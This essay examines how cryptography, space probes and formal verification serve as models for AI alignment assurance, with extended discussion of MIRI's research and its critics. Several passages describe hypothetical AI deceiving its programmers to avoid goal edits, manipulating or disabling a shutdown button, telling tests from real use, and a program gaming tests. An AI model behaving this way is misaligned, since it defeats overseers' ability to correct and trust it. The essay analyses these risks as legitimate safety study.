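# Cryptography, space probes and verified software as models for alignment assurance

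## Alignment, assurance and formal proof: the background

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, based on evidence that other people can check. A developer could build an aligned system and have no way to show that it is aligned, or could feel sure of a system that later turns out to be misaligned.

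Several older fields provide assurance for systems that must not fail. Banks depend on ciphers that attackers try to break every day, and spacecraft engineers launch probes that nobody can visit for repairs. People who want strong grounds for trusting advanced AI have borrowed from these fields in two different ways.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies the risks from AI systems smarter than people. For years it concentrated on the mathematical theory of such systems. In a 2016 Stanford talk, *The AI Alignment Problem*, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compared alignment with rockets, space probes and cryptography to argue that alignment is hard.

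Provable-safety research programmes seek mathematical guarantees about what an AI system or its outputs can do. Their proponents look to methods that have already worked on ordinary software, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several of these programmes under one definition.

### Written programs and trained networks

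A conventional program is a list of instructions that someone wrote. In a program that sorts numbers, the programmer can point to the line that compares two of them and explain what it is for. If the output is wrong, some line is wrong, and the programmer can find and change it.

Most current AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, are neural networks. A network is a huge collection of numbers, called weights. The input is turned into numbers too, and layer after layer of arithmetic with the weights turns it into an output. Developers write the code for this arithmetic and for training, which adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs score better on some measure, such as how well they predict the next word of a text. Nobody picks the individual weights. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large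 language model* (2025) that the models learn their own strategies for solving problems during training, and that these strategies "arrive inscrutable" to the developers.

Assurance requires checking a system against a statement of what it should be. Developers write such statements about how a model should behave towards its users, but nobody has written one for its inner workings, so an engineer who inspects the weights has nothing to compare them with. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways training can go wrong. The measure that developers train on may differ from what they want. Or the measure may be right, but the network may still learn something else that scores well, such as taking control of the mechanism that assigns the score.

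### A thousand lists and all lists

A small program can illustrate the difference between testing and proof. To test a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers into ascending order, a programmer might run it on a thousand random lists and check the results. A single failure proves that the routine has a bug, but passing every test proves only that it works on those thousand lists. There are 10^20 possible lists of ten whole numbers between 0 and 99 alone.

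The passes do provide some statistical evidence. If the routine failed on a fraction p of the generator's lists, the chance of a thousand passes in a row would be (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. So the programmer can be fairly confident that the routine fails on fewer than three lists in a thousand, provided that future lists come from the same source as the test lists. This estimate doesn't apply to lists that an attacker has picked to make the routine fail.

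With AI systems the proviso is much less likely to hold. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a human stepping in. That record supports a low failure rate only until other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Unlike a sorting routine, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

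Proof works on the program's text instead of its outputs. *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of an online programming course, carries out the exercise for a method known as insertion sort. The routine returns an empty list unchanged. Given any other list, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then slots the number back in just before the first entry that is at least as large. The proof that its output is always in order goes by induction:

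1. An empty list is in order, since it has no entries that could be out of order.
2. Slotting a number into an ordered list, in the way described, leaves the list in order.
3. Suppose the routine works on every list of length n. Given a list of length n + 1, it sets one number aside and sorts the remaining n correctly, by supposition. By step 2, putting the number back keeps the order. So the routine works on every list of length n + 1.

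Step 1 covers length 0. Step 3 then gives length 1, then length 2, and so on. A few lines of reasoning therefore prove infinitely many cases, including the ones an attacker would choose.

The approach used in this toy exercise has also caught a real fault. Tim Peters designed the sorting routine TimSort in 2002 for the programming language Python. It later became the default in Java and on Android phones, so it runs on billions of devices. TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order, records their lengths, and merges them. The record can be short as long as each stretch is longer than the next two combined, because the lengths then grow so fast that even an enormous list contains only a few stretches. TimSort was meant to enforce this rule by checking the last three stretches each time it added one. De Gouw and de Boer, of the Dutch research institute CWI, tried with colleagues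 to prove the routine correct but could not, because checking the last three stretches does not guarantee the rule for all the others. They then built a list that broke the rule, overflowed the record and crashed the program. CWI explained that random tests were unlikely to trigger the crash because it needs a large input arranged in a specific way. An earlier attempt to fix the error had also failed.

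The repair was to check four stretches instead of three. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) proves that the repaired version does not have this particular bug. The proof took more than two million inference steps, thousands of them done by hand, which is a lot of work for one routine in a standard library.

Both proofs also depend on how the programs are built. Insertion sort has a part whose job we can state in a sentence (put this number where it belongs), and the proof works by showing that the part does that job. A trained network does not come divided into parts with stated jobs.

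### What "correct" leaves out

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a model of the system meets the specification. For a sorting program, an obvious first attempt at a specification is "for every input list, the output is in ascending order".

A routine that discards its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by trial and selection, describes a similar case. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested GenProg, a system that repairs faulty code by generating variants and keeping those that pass the most tests, on a buggy sorting program. The tests measured whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that passed them by always returning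 an empty list.

A second clause fixes this by requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. This clause is too weak alone, since a routine that returns the list unchanged would satisfy it. Together the two clauses define what people mean by sorting, though they do not limit the routine's running time or memory use.

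The specification gap is the difference between what someone formally specified and what people wanted. Sorting has almost no gap, because everyone agrees what a sorted list is and two clauses can express it. Yudkowsky's Stanford talk, abridged as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, gives an example with a large gap. A robot must fill a cauldron, and its programmers give it a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The programmers also care whether the workshop floods and whether anyone gets hurt, but the score includes neither. The score also gives the robot no reason to stop, because one more bucket always makes it very slightly more probable that the cauldron is full.

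Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is a serious obstacle for their own programme. Proving that an AI system never takes an action that harms a person requires mathematical definitions of harm and causation, and they grant that neither is easy to formalise in general. The proof would also need a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, because whether an action does harm depends on what happens next. The sorting proof needed no world model because it concerned only the list.

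Engineers have long separated these two questions. In NASA's terms, verification shows that "the product was done right" and validation that "the right product was done". The empty-list program would pass verification against the one-clause specification but fail validation as soon as anyone used it. A formal proof is purely a form of verification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to AI. It puts defining a system's purpose under specification and validation, and treats whether the finished system meets that specification as a separate question.

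### Who checks the proof

Proofs about programs are long and tedious, and people make mistakes in them. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. It can be simple because it doesn't have to find the proof. Lean, a language in which people write both programs and proofs about them, works this way. The software that searches for a proof can be elaborate, but it must produce one in a simple core language, which a small checker called the kernel then examines. *What is the kernel?* calls this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion. It is attractive for AI because nobody has to trust the person or program that found the proof.

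They do have to trust other things. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean: the specification, the checker, the model of the hardware and any other assumptions. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, which no checker can determine. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that anyone who relies on the running program, and not just on a theorem about it, must also trust the compiler.

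Two incidents in 2026 show where problems with formal proof tend to arise. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes setting an AI agent to attack lean-zip, a file-compression program with Lean proofs that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code, but they did find a crash in a part that no proof covered and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that in July Ramana Kumar published a forged Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, and that the kernel accepted it. The flaw would have let a malicious author prove anything, and Lean's developers fixed it within days. A proof still requires trust, but in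 a much shorter list of things than a whole program, and people can examine that list.

### Arguing from another field

An argument from engineering analogy draws a conclusion about AI from a method that has proved useful in another field. Some features of that field made the method necessary, and others made it possible. The reader has to ask which of these features AI shares.

Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers needed theory because a bridge must carry loads that its builders cannot test beforehand, and because people die when it falls. They could develop it because they can measure how strong a girder is, calculate the forces on it, and count on next year's traffic and weather staying within a margin.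 Advanced AI plausibly shares the features that made theory necessary, but it is much less clear that it shares those that made theory possible. Nobody has a measure of strength for a network's learned strategies, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations.

The argument from shared difficulty is that AI needs as much care as the field it is compared with. It requires only that AI have the features that made care necessary in that field. The argument from shared method is that engineers can assure AI the way that field assures its own products. It also requires AI to have the features that made the method work, so it can fail even when the argument from difficulty holds.

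*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues partly from shared difficulty. It observes that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass exceptionally strict certification, and argues that AI should meet standards at least as strict because AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety. A reader can accept this argument while doubting that anyone will ever write an adequate world model, so the case for the world model needs separate support.

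Formal proof can also suit a problem that doesn't share the space probe's single chance of success. It suited TimSort very well, even though a crash there was a nuisance that a software update could fix. When Yudkowsky told his Stanford audience that alignment is "difficult like rockets are difficult", he was making a claim about difficulty, which would not be refuted if techniques from rocketry turned out to be useless for AI. Someone who cites seL4 as a reason to expect verified AI is making a claim about method, and has to show that an AI system resembles an operating-system kernel in the respects that let people prove things about it.

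## MIRI's argument from rockets, space probes and cryptography

Yudkowsky's remark about rockets was one of three comparisons in his 2016 talk, each illustrating a different way an AI project can go wrong. In MIRI's abridged transcript, he combines them into one piece of advice, which is to treat alignment "like a cryptographic rocket probe".

Yudkowsky used the rocket to illustrate stress. A launch strains a rocket's parts so much that things break which would hold up in ordinary engineering, and he expected the same of algorithms that run at a smarter-than-human level. An example from elsewhere in the talk illustrates this. Programmers want a robot to have few side effects, so they subtract from its score the number of things in its model of the world that an action disturbs. This works while the model is crude. Then the robot learns Newton's law of gravitation, by which moving any object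 very slightly affects every other. Every action now disturbs everything, so the penalty is always the same and no longer steers the robot away from any action, even though nobody changed the rule.

The space probe is an analogy for a system that is out of its builders' reach. Engineers can build a probe to accept software updates, but they cannot fix a fault that stops it from receiving them. An AI that could prevent people from changing it would be out of reach in the same sense, though critics dispute how few tries developers would get.

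Yudkowsky said that alignment is only "sort of" like cryptography because, unlike a cipher's attacker, an AI is not an adversary if everything goes right. But a system that searches a vast range of plans for the highest-scoring one may choose a plan that gets around a safeguard, simply because it scores well. He advised developers to avoid running such a search at all, even if they expect it to find nothing, rather than build a stronger safeguard. He also argued that an AI should be safe even if it suddenly became all-powerful. He didn't expect that to happen, but he reasoned that a design that would do harm with unlimited power is already looking for harmful options and failing to find them. He developed the comparison with cryptography in two dialogues on security in 2017.

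### Why good behaviour might not last

The comparisons rest on a claim about optimisation. The talk's slides, also published by MIRI, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. Yudkowsky calls this edge instantiation. Suppose a factory manager has ten units of power to divide between production and ventilation, and the owner scores the manager on output alone. The best-scoring plan gives production all ten units and ventilation none. The problem arises when something people value competes with what the objective measures, so a manager with power to spare would have no reason to switch off the fans.

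He illustrates the rest with a fable. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it can do this only by making people happy. After an upgrade it discovers that heroin would produce more smiles. The programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs, and the good behaviour returns. After another upgrade it finds that it could alter people's brains to make their own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. If X is the best-scoring plan and programmers penalise X, the new best plan may be a close variant of X that barely escapes the penalty. By now the AI can also predict that the programmers would edit its goal if they saw what it was planning, and that fewer smiles would follow, so it behaves in ways that reassure them.

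Thinking harder about an AI's goal in advance may do little to reveal its worst consequences, because people tend to skip plans that strike them as silly. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed at a conference that an AI should aim to compress the data it receives from its surroundings, since both science and art do something like that. Yudkowsky objected that a machine could score far better by generating encrypted data and then revealing the key, which would make a long, random-looking stream easy to compress.

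He illustrates the weakness of testing with two barrels. Someone who repeatedly draws a ball from one barrel and puts it back learns that barrel's mix of colours, but this guarantees nothing about the second barrel. Making an AI smarter amounts to changing barrels. According to the slides, the best option within a narrow range may be beneficial while the best option within a wider range, by the same criterion, is harmful. The sorting routine's thousand passes had the same weakness, but with AI the developers themselves cause the change each time they improve the system.

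The image is a bit too strong, though, because if the same person filled both barrels, the first is some evidence about the second. Successive AI models share training methods and much of their data, so good behaviour in one is some reason to expect it in the next. The fable shows that good behaviour can disappear as capability grows, but it can't show how often that will happen.

### The argument without the analogies

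Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs roughly like this:

1. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so an AI will not become benevolent merely by becoming smart.
2. Very different goals give an AI similar reasons to gather resources, avoid shutdown and protect its goal from editing.
3. A more capable AI chooses among more plans, and a goal that picked out good plans from a short list can pick out terrible ones from a longer list.
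4. Beyond some level of capability, people may be unable to stop or correct the AI.
5. Therefore developers cannot count on patching faults as they appear, or on a record of good behaviour by weaker versions. They need a reason, before they build the system, to expect that it will stay safe as it becomes more capable.

These steps don't involve rockets, probes or ciphers, so showing that an AI is unlike a rocket does not by itself refute any of them.

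Yudkowsky listed the assumptions that someone might reject. A person who thinks AI will never reach or surpass human level has little to worry about, and someone who expects slow progress can hope for a long series of warnings. He noted that people find rapid progress the most controversial of these assumptions, but argued that most of the disasters don't depend on it. In 2016 he also conceded that no existing AI was close to being able to recognize that its programmers might modify it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so that gap has narrowed.

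The conclusion asks for a reason to expect safety in advance, without saying where one might come from. MIRI looked for it in mathematics.

### What MIRI wanted from proof

Many people thought MIRI was promising a "provably friendly" AI ("friendly" is an older word for aligned). Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, tried to correct them in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), using examples from cryptography.

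In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone with an efficient way to break his cipher could also efficiently factor a certain large number. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the cipher much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, and Rabin's formal requirements did not cover this kind of attack. Security proofs are also sometimes wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof that contained an unnoticed error, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break the scheme.

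Muehlhauser drew the same conclusion about AI, that a proof of friendliness could have a specification gap or a mistake in its reasoning. He expected friendliness to be harder to define than security because it involves a lot of philosophy. He still thought a proof was worth having because it would raise confidence. He said MIRI's message was that a design with a proof "might work" and one without a proof "definitely won't".

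The second half of that slogan is much stronger than the examples justify. Banks rely on ciphers that nobody has proved secure. Someone who believes that an unproved AI is certain to fail must already think alignment is so hard that an attempt without theory has almost no chance of succeeding.

The post also quotes a 2005 message in which Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI with verified computer chips. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a chip design correct unaided within the age of the universe, but that people can supply the intermediate steps and a machine can then verify the whole proof. This approach attracted him because, if the logic is consistent, a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Its steps do not each carry an independent risk of error. By contrast, suppose an AI rewrites its own code 10,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent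 1-in-10,000 chance of corrupting its goal. The goal survives with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI with at least the deductive skill of a human mathematician could prove its own rewrites correct.

Here he was borrowing a method, unlike in the Stanford talk. Chip designers can use it because they have a written list of the chip's instructions and the result each should produce. An AI proving its rewrites correct would need a comparable statement of what it must do, and a mistake in that statement would carry through all ten thousand rewrites. Muehlhauser suggested that developers might need to verify only a top layer of control, designed with proof in mind, rather than the whole AI. They would still have to work out what to prove about that layer.

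### Highly reliable agent designs

MIRI's main research programme in those years aimed to supply the missing theory. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the search for highly reliable agent designs as an attempt to find an architecture that reliably pursues a set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, count the programme among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

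MIRI's researchers often asked whether they could write a program for a task if they had a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Yudkowsky defended this approach at Stanford using the history of chess. In the nineteenth century, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess because the opponent's moves are unpredictable. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play it perfectly, and 47 years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. After Shannon, the field "merely" needed faster algorithms. Yudkowsky's argument was that people who couldn't write a program even for an unlimited computer were, like Poe, confused about the task itself.

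By that test, even an off switch was an unsolved problem. The problem belongs to a neighbouring part of the agenda, on designs that tolerate human error, but it shows the style of work. Suppose the cauldron-filling robot has a suspend button. It scores 1 for a full cauldron if nobody presses the button (U_normal), and 1 for shutting down safely if somebody does (U_suspend). If its best plan fills the cauldron with probability 0.90, and it can shut down safely with probability 0.99, its expected score is higher with the button pressed, so it has a reason to trick someone into pressing it.

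The obvious repair is to add a correction to the score for shutting down:

θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend]

Here E is the expected score, and each maximum is over the robot's available actions. In the example θ is −0.09, so the robot expects a score of 0.90 whether or not the button is pressed, and gains nothing by causing a press. But it now behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. It has no reason to keep the button connected, and may build helpers that ignore it. Yudkowsky described a third attempt, which often had no solution, and called the problem open.

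A central question in MIRI's research programme was how an agent could trust a smarter successor. A program that plays noughts and crosses can check its replacement by running through every possible game. That won't work for a successor that thinks better than the original, because predicting its every move would take equal skill. Yet people can be confident that a strong chess program will beat them without knowing which moves it will make. MIRI wanted a formal version of that confidence. Its first attempt met an obstacle related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, since an agent that reasons by proof has trouble trusting another that uses equally powerful mathematics. MIRI also studied what probabilities an agent should assign to mathematical statements it has no time to work out, and how it should make decisions when others can predict or copy it.

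MIRI's research concerned machines that did not exist, so its supporters had to explain why it made sense to start so early. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* cites a precedent from computer security, where researchers studied covert channels, which leak information through parts of a system never meant for communication, decades before anyone saw one in the wild. The paper adds that nobody knows whether early work on AI will prove as useful. The security researchers also had the advantage of studying computers that already existed.

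### The Rocket Alignment Problem

By 2018 MIRI had spent years explaining why it worked on such remote-looking mathematics. Yudkowsky tried again that year with *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue set in a world with aeroplanes and crude rockets but without calculus or a theory of gravity. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks a pilot could reach the Moon by pointing the craft at it and correcting course along the way. Beth replies that nobody in their world knows what path leads to the Moon, and that steering fins may stop working high above the ground.

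Beth's institute is instead studying how fast a cannon must fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso can't see what cannons have to do with spaceflight, but someone who can't solve this problem isn't ready to plan a Moon landing. The ball stays at a constant height if gravity supplies exactly the acceleration that circular motion requires, so v²/R = g, and v = √(gR), about 7.9 kilometres a second. The cannonball corresponds to MIRI's work on trusting a successor, and the institute's struggle to add up ever smaller quantities corresponds to MIRI's work on mathematical uncertainty. Beth puts the present chance of success at roughly zero and wants to raise it above that, rather than from 99% to 100%.

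The dialogue thus claims that some engineering has to wait for theory. The history of rockets seems to be evidence against this. Chinese armies used gunpowder rockets by the thirteenth century, about four hundred years before Newton published his law of gravitation. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* dates the real development of astrodynamics, the theory of spacecraft motion, to work that began with Herrick in the 1930s.

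That history refutes the general rule that theory must come first, but Beth's claim is narrower. Her world already has rockets but lacks a way to aim one at a distant moving target. Nobody has reached the Moon without celestial mechanics, but nobody had to try, since Newton's laws were more than 250 years old by the time rockets could travel that far. Engineers without the theory might have launched a series of probes, fitted curves to their misses and eventually got there. Beth can rule this out only if an early miss would be a catastrophe, which requires the premise that people cannot correct a powerful AI. The dialogue assumes this premise without arguing for it.

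The Moon and planets already moved under the laws Newton wanted to find, and astronomers had recorded their positions for centuries. MIRI, by contrast, had no superhuman agent to observe, so it had little to check a theory of ideal agents against. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* also points out that mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient. The dialogue explains clearly how MIRI saw its own position. It's much weaker as evidence that MIRI was right, because the reader knows from the start that the missing theory exists and that Beth is looking in the right place.

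### Dewey's critique and the replies

The most careful outside assessment came in 2017 from Daniel Dewey, who was leading work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder that had supported MIRI. He agreed with MIRI that people might be unable to intervene once certain AI systems were running, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that developers should be very worried if they had no account of what their system was doing. But he doubted that highly reliable agent designs would provide that account.

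One reason was the record of similar theories. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, similar to what MIRI wanted. Dewey could find no case in which anyone had used a complete description of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He also gave weight to reviews of five MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy had requested from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Some reviewers found some of the work impressive, but overall the reviews suggested that it would reduce risk less than other research would.

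Dewey preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Following the researcher Paul Christiano, he argued that this would not require a perfect model of human values, because an AI with only a rough idea of what people want would still ask them before doing anything drastic, and could improve from there. He put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's programme would significantly help developers at about 20% if little other alignment research took place, and about 10% once he accounted for the alternatives. He still favoured funding some of MIRI's work because so few others were doing it.

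Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied that the danger lay in early decisions that look minor. His example was the C programming language. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and the choice was still causing security holes decades later. He did not expect a safe AI to be free of bugs or to come with a proof. He thought a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that didn't work, or one so plainly misaligned that its developers would know not to release it. He also thought AIXI mostly combined ideas that the field was already using, and that the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes gave a better picture of what basic theory can do.

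This is a fair answer to the complaint about precedents, since probability theory has helped people build AI. It also lowers the programme's ambitions. Shannon and Bayes gave engineers concepts to think with, whereas the argument from the Stanford talk required a reason to expect a particular system to stay safe. Concepts may be a necessary step towards such a reason, but Dewey questioned whether the programme's concepts would apply to the systems people actually build. He thought this least likely if advanced AI grew out of the machine learning of the time, as it has so far.

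*Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a more modest case for the work by the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. She wrote that MIRI relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring, so its research was useful as part of a portfolio even if those assumptions were controversial. A funder can accept this argument without expecting the programme to succeed, and Dewey's own recommendation comes close to it.

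### From a research programme to a call to stop

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Steven Adler's review of the book notes that they do not consider alignment impossible. They hold that people may get only one try at it with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. That premise goes back to the space probe analogy of 2016, but their account of how things go wrong has changed. In the Stanford fable, programmers write a goal and patch it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares now describe developers growing an AI whose drives relate only loosely to what the developers intended. The new account fits trained networks better, but it adds a difficulty because there is no written goal to inspect.

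*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of the book's online supplement, adds nuclear engineering to the older comparisons. It allows that alignment could in one way be easier than building a nuclear power plant, because people who fully understood AI could choose how their system thinks, while nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. It adds that nobody is anywhere near that level of understanding. Nuclear weapons designers, by contrast, can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, and when a power plant explodes, the rest of the world can learn from the accident.

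Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, relies more on Chernobyl. The Soviet engineers had a written theory of why their reactor would not explode, and they had handbooks in the control room. Reactors of that design ran for years before one blew up. A commenter on the essay adds that at least two people had already worked out, in classified reports, how an explosion could happen. The manuals forbade operators to come near those conditions, but the control system did not display the key quantity, which someone had to calculate on a computer in another building.

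The Chernobyl reactor therefore illustrates a different point from the rocket in the 2018 dialogue, where people cannot reach the Moon because they lack the theory. At Chernobyl, people had the theory and still failed, so a field without one should expect to do worse. This strengthens the case that alignment is difficult, but also makes theory look like less of a remedy.

The authors no longer present mathematics as the solution. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, another page of the supplement, opens with "No". Any such proof would depend on assumptions about the physical world, and the authors use an attack called rowhammer to show how these can fail. By rapidly changing the memory cells on either side of a protected cell, a program can disturb the protected cell electrically and alter it without writing to it. A proof based on idealised transistors would have wrongly ruled this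 out. Yudkowsky insists in the 2026 essay that MIRI never expected to prove an AI safe. The 2013 post supports him on guarantees, although in 2005 he did hope for provably correct rewrites.

They want a halt instead. They compare AI development to a car heading for a cliff, a situation in which nobody would waste time discussing the airbags. Yudkowsky's essay makes the same point with a nuclear reactor. A good engineer would refuse to build one that uses only plain water to absorb neutrons, because water also slows neutrons, which helps the reaction along, and because nobody can add or remove water as quickly as a control rod. He thinks that people who knew their limits would, for a similar reason, refuse to build a superintelligence with present methods.

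In *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, a 2023 discussion of a failed SpaceX launch, one commenter complained that Yudkowsky calls advanced AI an unprecedented threat but also likens it to other things. The supplement answers that the analogies apply only in narrow ways. That is consistent, but it means the case for a halt has to rest on the claims about AI itself. A nuclear engineer who rejects the water-cooled design can explain the physics that makes it dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to general features of optimisation and to how little anyone understands about trained networks, but they have no comparable calculation for AI.

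## The security mindset applied to AI

Yudkowsky developed the cryptography comparison from the 2016 talk further than the other two. In two fictional dialogues published in 2017, he argued that people who build powerful AI need a way of thinking that good security engineers have and most other people lack.

The term "security mindset" comes from Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained no ants, only a card for the buyer to send in with an address for the company to mail them to. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote down. He had a similar reaction to SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought of painting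 it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

Schneier writes that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how things "can be made to fail". Some of his readers objected that good engineers think about failure constantly. One reader answered that engineers mostly plan for failures nobody intends, such as floods or lightning strikes, whereas security people plan for someone looking for the weak point.

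Schneier suspected that this habit is harder to teach than cryptography. *Security is Mathematics*, a reply to his essay, disagrees, arguing that universities have spent centuries training people to question hidden assumptions.

### Two ways to protect a password

The first dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, is a conversation between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional who mostly speaks for Yudkowsky. Coral divides Schneier's idea into ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, and deep security, which means reducing the number of assumptions a system's safety depends on.

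Coral's main example is a computer that checks passwords. The obvious design stores everyone's password in a file. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the file, so they hide it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it as well. But the computer must decrypt the file whenever someone logs in, so the key must be on the computer too. Amber would hide the key in a second protected place, and Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys in seven places. Seven would hardly be safer than two, because an attacker who can read one hidden file has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can read the rest too. Each hiding place also needs its own code, which may contain a bug that lets the attacker in.

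The deeper solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password. A one-way hash is a calculation that is easy to run forwards and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who copies the file still has no password to type in, so the programmer no longer needs to assume that nobody can read the file.

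Other assumptions remain, for instance that users pick passwords that are hard to guess. Coral would still protect the file in case someone has secretly broken the hash. She accepts extra layers of defence as long as the main one is supposed to work without them.

Her other example comes from *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, and assumed that any replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, including bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid would have asked how likely this was, while someone with the deeper skill would have noticed the assumption and changed the system so that it no longer relied on it. The developers of OpenBSD,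 an operating system built for security, treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical hole for much the same reason. A crash proves that they have misunderstood their own code, so they don't know what else it might do.

### How assumptions add up

Coral calls the reasoning behind a system's security its safety story, and suggests writing it down as plain statements of fact. "Nobody can guess the password" won't do, because it only restates what the designer hopes. A better version has two parts:

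- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which means roughly that an attacker faces 2^50 equally likely possibilities.
- No attacker gets more than a trillion guesses.

Since 2^50 is about 1.1 × 10^15, a trillion guesses would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a given password. For the limit of a trillion, Coral also assumes that the system accepts one guess per second on each connection, that the attack lasts less than a month, and that the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is at most 7.8 × 10^11 guesses, which is under a trillion.

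This arithmetic also assumes that the attacker guesses through the login page. Someone who has stolen the hashes can test guesses on their own machines without the one-second wait. The entropy figure is a problem too because, as one reader pointed out, entropy depends on how the user chose the password, and a website that sees only "aaaaaaaaaa" can't tell whether a random generator produced it.

Small doubts about each assumption add up quickly. Suppose a safety argument depends on ten independent assumptions, and its designer is 95% sure of each. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the designer finds a design that needs only five of them, the chance rises to 77%. If the ten assumptions tend to be true or false together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than 60%, but few designers know how closely their assumptions are linked.

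Independence matters for backups as well. If either of two defences is enough to stop an attack, and each fails 5% of the time, both fail together only 0.25% of the time, provided that the failures are unrelated. Amber thought her design was safer because an attacker would have to steal both the file and the key, but an attacker who found one way to read the disk could get both. The number of assumptions a design relies on isn't all that matters, though, because, as Coral notes, two true assumptions are better than one false one.

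### The logistic success curve

In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million to build drones for buying and selling goods in poor countries. She worries that people will trick the drones into handing over money. The company's head, Mr Topaz, replies that of course nobody will program the drones to give money to just anyone. The company plans to start thinking about security once it has a working prototype and a small pilot market. Amber begs Coral to help, since raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to even 10% would be worth a lot.

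Coral answers that chances like these don't rise by adding percentage points. Help multiplies the odds. If a project succeeds with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and help that multiplies the odds by k gives a new probability of

p′ = kp / (1 − p + kp)

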